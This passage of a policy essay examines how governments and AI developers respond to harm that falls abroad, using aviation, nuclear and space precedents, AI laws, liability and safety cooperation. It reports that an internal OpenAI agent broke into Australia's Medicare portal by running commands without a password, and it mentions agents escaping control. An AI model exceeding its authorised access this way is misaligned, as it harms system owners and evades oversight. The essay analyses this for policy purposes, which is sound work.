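The FAA has moved faster after accidents at home. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 similar planes the next day. In January 2013, it grounded Boeing's 787 nine days after a battery fire on a parked plane in Boston, though by then another battery had failed in Japan.

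These comparisons suggest that a first crash in the United States would have brought a quicker response, but neither is a close match. A missing panel is an obvious fault, and by 2024 the FAA was under pressure to make up for its earlier handling of the MAX. The Lion Air crash could also have had causes other than the plane's design, and Indonesian investigators later found that poor maintenance and the crew's actions had contributed. Still, some Americans may have been too ready to blame foreigners. Two months after the second crash, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transport committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

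The order of the groundings suggests a bias toward a country's own manufacturer. The Ethiopian crash happened abroad for both Australia and the United States, but Australia grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA also had a local reason to act, because Americans were flying on the MAX every day. Unlike the countries that acted sooner, the United States was Boeing's home state, and the FAA had approved the plane. China, which also moved quickly, had its own interests, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. The location of the crashes probably delayed the American response, but the interests of the home state may have delayed it just as much.

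Boeing eventually paid far more than its treatment of the risk would suggest. In January 2020, it put the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation and concessions to airlines. A year later, it settled a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA for $2.5 billion. Most of that was for airlines, but it included $500 million for the victims' families and a fine of about $244 million. In 2025, after prosecutors accused Boeing of breaking that agreement, it accepted a new one worth about $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the case. The total is about $20 billion, leaving out the settlement's money for airlines, which may overlap with the earlier figure. It also excludes most of the private settlements with families and Boeing's lost sales. In 2019, Airbus delivered 863 aircraft and Boeing delivered 380.

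American regulators at the time valued preventing a death at about $10 million, which would put the loss of 346 lives at about $3.5 billion. Boeing lost almost six times as much, even though nearly all of the victims were foreign. If it had foreseen the crashes, self-interest alone would have led it to use a second sensor and train pilots properly. Boeing seems to have misjudged the risk more than it discounted foreign lives, at least before the first crash.

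Most of the $20 billion came from planes that Boeing could not deliver and customers it had let down. An AI developer is less exposed to such costs when its system harms people abroad who are not its customers. The companies whose servers AI agents broke into in 2026, for example, had no orders with the developer to cancel.

### The bomber crashes at Palomares and Thule

Harm abroad also helped to end a dangerous Cold War practice. In the early 1960s, the United States kept B-52 bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air at all hours, so that a Soviet surprise attack could not destroy all of them on the ground. Accidents at home did not stop these flights. In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later judged that only one switch had kept one of the bombs from exploding.

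On 17 January 1966, a US B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling above the Spanish village of Palomares, and seven of the eleven airmen died. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell on land, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. The fourth fell into the sea, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover it. Within two weeks of the accident, the United States had promised to stop flying nuclear weapons over Spain, and the Spanish government had banned such flights.

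Elsewhere, the flights continued on a smaller scale. In 1966, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed ending them, partly to save money and partly because missiles and early-warning radar had made them less necessary. Military leaders objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day.

On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of one of those bombers, and it crashed near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. One of the seven crew members died, and plutonium spread across the sea ice. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which officially did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory, although a Danish prime minister had secretly indicated in 1957 that he would not object to them. The United States took nuclear weapons off the airborne patrols within days.

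The crashes abroad thus led the United States to end the flights, which it had continued after the accident over North Carolina. Spain and Denmark both hosted American bases, so the United States had reason to care what they thought, even though any harm to health from the plutonium would fall mostly on foreigners. But the flights were also much less valuable by 1968, when the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles on land and hundreds more in submarines. In 1961 it had relied mainly on bombers. If the Thule crash had happened then, the flights might well have continued.

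The United States also eliminated only part of the risk. Until 1991, it kept nuclear-armed bombers on the ground, ready to take off within minutes. Most were at bases in the United States, where an accident would mainly have harmed Americans.

### China's rules on generative AI

Lawmakers can decide in advance whether to protect people abroad. Article 2 of China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, covers anyone who uses the technology to offer services to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption, and the government probably added it to avoid slowing research and business use.

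A Chinese company whose chatbot served only users in Brazil would therefore be outside the measures, including their rules on training data, illegal content and users' complaints. Other Chinese laws, such as those on data security, might still apply, but they do not replace these rules. Chinese developers also publish models that anyone abroad can download and run. The measures do not cover those copies because they regulate services offered to the public in China.

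Under Article 20, if a service offered in China from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it. The measures therefore protect people in mainland China from both foreign and domestic services, but they don't protect people elsewhere from Chinese services.

This may matter less for accidents than it seems. Many Chinese developers offer the same model at home and abroad, so foreign users get some benefit from its testing in China. But several of the rules concern political content, and preventing a chatbot from criticising the Chinese government does not make it less likely to give dangerous medical advice.

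### The European Union and the export of banned systems

The European Union's AI Act covers more foreign companies than China's measures do, but mostly to protect people in Europe. Under Article 2, it applies to any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to companies outside the EU when people use their system's output in the EU. A firm in Singapore that uses AI to screen job applicants for a bank in Frankfurt is covered, even if the software never runs in Europe.

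Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of uses, such as some kinds of social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. No one may put a system for these uses on the market, put it into service or use it. But the Act defines the first two acts to cover only the EU market and supply for use in the EU. On a plain reading, a European company can build a banned system at home and sell it only to buyers outside the EU.

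While lawmakers were negotiating the Act, Amnesty International and other campaigners asked them to close this gap. In 2020, Amnesty had reported that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands sold surveillance technology to Chinese buyers, including public security agencies. When the European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, Amnesty complained that it still allowed companies to export systems banned in the EU.

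The complaint is right about sales, but the Act also covers deployers based in the EU, so a European company that itself used a banned system on people abroad might break the law. A separate EU regulation also requires a licence to export some surveillance technology when there is a risk that the buyer will use it for repression or serious human rights abuses. Most of the banned systems are dangerous because of what their buyers intend, so the Act's failure to cover exports is mainly a gap in the rules on misuse, but it affects accidents too. The Act's safety requirements for high-risk systems, many of which do not yet apply, concern systems supplied or used in the EU, so a European company could sell a less carefully tested version of its medical software in Kenya without breaking them.

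The reporting rules are also local. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the EU country where it happened. If the same product injures somebody in Kenya, this rule doesn't identify an EU authority to receive the report. An official who relied on these reports would see the accidents in the EU and could easily miss the others, much as Chinese officials missed pollution where nobody measured it.

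The Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models are less limited to harm in Europe. Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and it does not say that the incident must happen in Europe. The Act does define systemic risks, which these providers must reduce, by their effect on the EU market. But any loss of control serious enough to worry EU officials would probably affect Europe as well as other places, and a provider can hardly reduce that risk for Europe alone.

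### State laws in the United States

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models, that do not depend on where the victims are. California's, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition does not require the people or property to be in California or the United States, so an accident that killed 100 people in Indonesia could meet it.

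New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, uses nearly the same definition after amendments in 2026. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which would include nearly every leading model.

The lawmakers may not have been thinking of foreigners. A threshold of 50 people is simpler to write without a residence test, and the disasters they feared, such as an engineered pathogen, would cross state borders. Covering foreign victims also adds little burden for developers, because these laws mostly require them to publish plans and report incidents. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is for breaking those rules, not for causing the harm.

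California's definition restricts the kind of accident more than where it happens. It covers a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control. Software that killed hundreds of people through an ordinary design error, as MCAS did, would probably not qualify, whether it killed them in Jakarta or in San Francisco.

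## Liability, market access and joint safety work as answers to foreign costs

If the law of a developer's home state does not protect people harmed abroad, they need another way to make accidents costly for the developer. Australia has been looking for one since September 2026, when it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website three months earlier.

### The Medicare portal

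The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs events from emails and texts that a minister gave to parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run its commands without a password. It read internal files and retrieved some unpublished data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

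Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, apparently did not notice the incident until OpenAI told it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the agency's inbox for public tips 29 days later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after that. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had also obtained information from a Victorian health reporting system and a New South Wales database of fires.

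Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, at first promised that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, 24 September 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said that the company would now notify victims of such breaches immediately (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear.

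By November, few of the promised consequences remained. Albanese called the direct effects of the break-in minor, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an AI-assisted news summary, reported that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia does not appear to have asked for compensation either. So far, only California seems to have sued over the Australian intrusions, which its complaint lists among many others.

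OpenAI did spend money reviewing its agents' activity. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) put the cost at more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month. But the review also covers the Hugging Face break-in and, like the pauses in training, is better counted as safety spending than as a price paid for harming Australia.

Australia's main response has been to plan new laws, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. A regulator would be able to fine frontier developers, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials will consider making it a crime for a company to take no reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations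 on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no duty to report incidents. Until a law passes, developers decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about a break-in, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament. Both companies would welcome a duty to report, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Such a duty works only if being caught hiding an accident costs a developer much more than reporting it. Suppose a reported accident costs the developer 10 and a hidden one has a 20 percent chance of being discovered. The developer is then better off hiding the accident unless discovery would cost it more than 50. In the Medicare case, the chance of discovery may have been far below 20 percent. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which would lower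 the cost of reporting.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has made it easier for individuals to sue over harm from software. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces a law from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if the victim cannot show that the manufacturer was careless. The old law left unclear whether software was a product. The new one explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet.

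Victims of software made outside the EU gain most from the rules on whom they can sue. Besides the manufacturer, they can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires many foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, so a victim may have a defendant in the EU. Courts can also order a developer to disclose evidence. If a product is so complex that the victim would struggle to prove a defect or its effects, a court can presume them once the victim shows they are likely. The directive also ends the option for EU countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from one defect at €70 million or more.

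If the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal had broken into a French ministry, though, the directive would not have helped the ministry. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. OpenAI had also not put the agent on the market. A Parisian whose mental illness grew worse because of a chatbot would have a better chance, since the directive counts medically recognised psychological harm as injury.

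She would still have to show that the chatbot was defective. Even then, the developer could escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless her country had removed that defence. Courts have yet to decide how the defence applies to AI models, whose developers often cannot explain the models' behaviour.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might also have helped companies and governments. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts presume that a developer's or user's breach of duty caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A French company in Hugging Face's position would therefore depend mainly on its contracts and ordinary French law.

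### Suing and collecting abroad

A victim who wins in France or Australia may still have to collect the money in California. American courts usually enforce foreign awards of compensation if the trial was fair, but they don't enforce foreign fines. Defamation awards are harder to collect because a 2010 law allows American courts to enforce them only if they are consistent with American free-speech protections. The Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to bribery could therefore have won in Australia and still been unable to collect from OpenAI's American assets.

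Foreign victims can instead sue in the developer's home country. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in December 1984, the Indian government sued Union Carbide, the American parent company, in New York. In 1986, the judge sent the case to India, where most of the witnesses and evidence were. India had sought about $3 billion and settled for $470 million in 1989. An AI developer that trains and runs its model in California would find it harder to argue that the evidence was elsewhere.

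Damages can also be hard to collect from a company that owns nothing in the country it harmed. Courts in Ecuador ordered Chevron to pay about $9.5 billion for oil pollution, but it had no significant assets there. An American judge ruled in 2014 that the plaintiffs' lawyers had won by fraud, and the plaintiffs failed to collect in other countries. Fraud on that scale is unusual, but a developer that serves a country only over the internet also lacks significant assets there for courts to seize. If the deployer is a foreign army, victims can rarely sue, because courts normally give foreign states immunity for military acts.

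### Charging for disasters that nobody could pay for

An accident could also be so large that the developer could not pay for the damage, or that no court would be left to order payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed that when a smaller accident shows that a developer also risked a disaster too large to compensate, the court should add punitive damages for that larger risk.

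Suppose a flaw in a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, for an expected cost of $100 million. The same flaw has a 2 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that does $20 million in damage. To make the developer expect to pay the $100 million, a court would have to charge it $5 billion ($100 million divided by 0.02) if the smaller accident happened. The developer would then have a reason to fix the flaw before either accident.

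American courts would have to change their practice to award such a sum. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a limit that Weil wants to remove. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are 250 times the compensation. Many developers could not pay $5 billion, so Weil would also require them to carry insurance.

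A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. Two experts could easily differ by a factor of 100, and the damages would be wrong by the same factor. If no smaller accidents came first, or if the precautions against small accidents did nothing to prevent large ones, the threat of punitive damages would not make the disaster less likely.

If 90 percent of the $1 trillion loss would fall abroad and the court counted only domestic losses, the award would shrink from $5 billion to $500 million. Even the full award might not prevent a race towards a shared disaster, because in Tan's model liability has to equal twice each racer's loss to stop such a race.

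### When the home state has to pay

Governments can bring claims against each other for cross-border harm. In the classic case, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held it responsible for the company's conduct. The tribunal ruled that no state may allow fumes from its territory to cause serious injury in another state when clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

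The compensation was modest. Canada had already agreed to pay $350,000 for earlier damage, and the tribunal awarded $78,000 of the roughly $2 million that the United States claimed for later years. The tribunal also limited the smelter's emissions, which did more than the payments to prevent further damage.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set out a broader duty for states to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad. These measures include assessing dangerous activities before authorising them and warning other countries of an emergency without delay. The duty is to make a proper effort, so a home state that had required sensible tests might owe nothing if a model failed anyway.

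The articles are not a treaty, and they cover only activities that risk harm through their physical consequences. An escaped pathogen would qualify, but unauthorised access to data probably wouldn't. Even when the physical harm is plain, governments might not bring claims. No state brought one against the Soviet Union after Chernobyl's fallout spread across much of Europe.

Space law is stricter. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for the damage its spacecraft does on the ground, however careful the state was. If several states took part in the launch, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Under a similar rule for AI, victims would not have to decide whether the home state or the deploying jurisdiction was more to blame.

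The convention had its main test after Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over about 124,000 square kilometres. Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million, which covered only its extra costs. Although the rule was clear and there was no doubt about whose satellite it was, Canada accepted C$3 million in 1981, about a fifth of what it had spent, and the Soviet Union did not admit liability.

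The Soviet Union launched no more of these satellites for about two years. It then resumed launches, which continued until 1988, with a backup system that ejected the reactor's fuel to burn up high in the atmosphere. A bill of C$3 million can hardly explain the new safety system. Embarrassment probably mattered more, as did the loss of a satellite that the Soviet navy used to track American warships.

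Still, partial payment can affect a government's decisions if it expects to pay for every accident. Suppose a home state's residents would suffer a quarter of the harm. If the state ignored the rest, it would require only precautions that prevented harm worth more than four times their cost. If it expected to pay for a fifth of the harm abroad, it would count 40 percent of the total, and the threshold would fall to 2.5 times. The state would then have to make its developers take these precautions, because a payment from taxpayers does not by itself cost developers anything.

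### Access to a large market

A government can also keep a product out until the developer meets its safety rules, which can protect people in other countries too. In 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, the United States began to require double hulls on new tankers that called at its ports, whatever flag they flew. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a similar rule in 1992. Since a tanker has the same hull in every port, coasts far from America benefited. However, large oil spills had been declining since the 1970s, so double hulls explain only part of the later decline.

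The law professor Anu Bradford calls Europe's influence of this kind the Brussels effect. Companies follow EU rules worldwide because the European market is too valuable to leave and one version of a product is cheaper than two. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected parts of the AI Act to spread this way, especially among large American companies with systems the Act treats as high-risk. Safety work on the basic model is most likely to spread, because training a second model is expensive.

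Developers comply when a rule requires little of them. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country. The service returned within about a month, after OpenAI added privacy information and an age check. But in 2024, Meta withheld from Europe a model that could process images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

A developer in a race can rationally leave a profitable market to avoid its safety rule. Suppose the developer's stakes are 350, as in the high-stakes case of the two-racer game, and a foreign safety rule would lower its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Complying would reduce its expected payoff by 17.5. The developer would therefore leave a market worth 10, but it would comply if two such markets had the same rule, because together they are worth 20.

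Australia's plan relies on this kind of pressure. Its standards would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate there, and ABC News reports that they would require security controls at every stage of development. They could therefore cover agents like the unreleased OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal. But Australia is a small market, and The Straits Times describes its government as keen to attract investment from American AI companies. Australia would have more influence if the EU or several other countries adopted the same standards.

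The home state may also defend its companies. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services that fell mainly on American firms, and Canada dropped the tax within days. A government might be less willing to drop a safety rule than a tax, at least after a serious accident.

Conditions on market access do least to improve safety when the race is between states, because armies don't need foreign customers for their own weapons. China also has little market access to withdraw from OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither offers its services in the mainland. And blocking a company's chatbot may not keep out an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control.

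### Why a racer might make its rival safer

Someone who would suffer from a rival's accident can try to prevent it by making the rival's system safer. In the two-racer game, suppose both racers go fast and an accident by either does 100 of harm to each. One racer has a technique that halves the harm from its own accidents without slowing it down. If it shares the technique, it avoids 50 of harm whenever the rival wins, which is half the time, so it gains 25 on average.

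If all accident costs were local, a developer or state that gave a rival a safety technique would gain nothing, because the rival's accidents would hurt only the rival. The giver would be worse off if the technique also helped the rival win. Foreign costs that fall on the giver create the same reason to share as common costs do.

Sharing a safety technique can backfire through risk compensation if the rival was being careful. In the common case with stakes of 150, a shared technique that cut the harm to each racer from 100 to 40 would lead both to go fast, and each racer's expected payoff would fall from 75 to 35.

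In the early 1960s, the United States had a strong reason to make Soviet nuclear weapons safer, since a missile launched without permission could have hit an American city. It had begun to fit some of its own weapons with permissive action links, locks that disable a weapon until someone enters a code. In December 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton described American safeguards in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones. The Soviet Union later used locks, but it is hard to say how much the speech contributed.

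The disclosure gave away little military advantage, because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful or easier to build. The United States does not seem to have offered to make Soviet launch pads safer, although the R-16 explosion had killed scores of people in 1960. That explosion harmed only the Soviet Union, and a safer launch pad might have brought the missile into service sooner. The comparison is imperfect because Moscow was hiding the disaster.

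*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) argues that a state can share a simple safety idea by describing it, but sharing a complex method requires experts from both countries to work closely together. That collaboration takes trust and may expose secrets. An AI developer could easily tell a rival to monitor its agents' internet traffic, but helping the rival build a good monitoring system might reveal how the developer's own models work.

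### What nuclear operators did after Chernobyl

In May 1989, three years after Chernobyl, nuclear plant operators from East and West met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Engineers from other companies inspect each member's plants and give the operator a confidential report. Members also tell each other about faults and near misses.

An accident at one plant could hurt all the operators, largely regardless of where the fallout landed. Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power in many countries. Italians voted against it in 1987, and Italy then closed its remaining plants. Another disaster anywhere could have turned the public against operators whose own plants were safe.

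AI accidents may be starting to impose similar costs. Australia's planned rules would apply to every frontier developer, including those with no connection to the Medicare portal. This gives developers some reason to care how well rivals contain their agents. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's public models for unsafe behaviour and published the results.

Nuclear operators found it easier to cooperate on safety than AI developers do, because most sold electricity in separate territories. Making a reactor in Ukraine safer did not take customers from an operator in France. AI developers compete for the same customers, so advice that makes a rival's agent more reliable may also help the rival sell it.

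WANO did not prevent the 2011 disaster at Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors operated by one of its members, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, melted down. Its inspections had concentrated on how well staff ran a plant. After the disaster, WANO gave more attention to plant design and emergency planning.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could instead offer rivals knowledge in exchange for leaving the race. Stafford and Trager, who also worked on *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model such deals in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspects them to check that they are not building weapons.

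An invented example, simpler than their model, shows why the harm to each side matters. If a laggard races, it has a 20 percent chance of taking a prize of 100 from the leader, but it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each side it harmed 100. The table shows how much the leader's knowledge would have to be worth to the laggard for it to stop racing, and the most the leader could lose by sharing that knowledge and still be no worse off than in a race.

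| Who suffers in the disaster | The laggard needs more than | The leader would give up to |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 30 |
| Only the laggard | 10 | 20 |
| Only the leader | 20 | 30 |

A deal is possible in all three cases, because a laggard that races takes as much from the leader as it expects to win. But the range of acceptable deals is twice as wide when an accident would harm both.

However, the laggard might take the knowledge and race anyway. If the knowledge raised its chance of winning from 20 to 35 percent, racing would be worth 25 to it instead of 10 in the cases where it shares the harm. The leader could reduce this risk by releasing the knowledge in stages and inspecting the laggard before each one. It could also offer a share of the profits or access to a finished system, which would reveal less about how to build one.

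Nuclear history shows how such a deal can fail. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Some may have sought the help because they already wanted weapons, although Fuhrmann tried to account for this.

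### The channel between the United States and China

Rivals can also reduce the harm from accidents by warning each other about them. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported. China described the talks only as an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, so there has been little time to see whether the channel works.

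Joint safety work may be most useful for preventing misunderstandings. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, China might think the attack was deliberate. Both governments have a selfish reason to avoid this, because mistaken retaliation could start a conflict that harmed them both. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same reason in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any nuclear accident that might lead to war.

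A communication channel between governments helps only if the other side answers. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials struggled to reach their counterparts in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

Governments also have to know about an accident before they can warn anyone. No hotline could have warned Australia in June 2026, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done. OpenAI knew by mid-August, and Australia could have found out about a month sooner if a law had required the company to tell the US government immediately. The channel with Beijing will need the same kind of law in both the US and China to carry warnings about accidents inside private companies.
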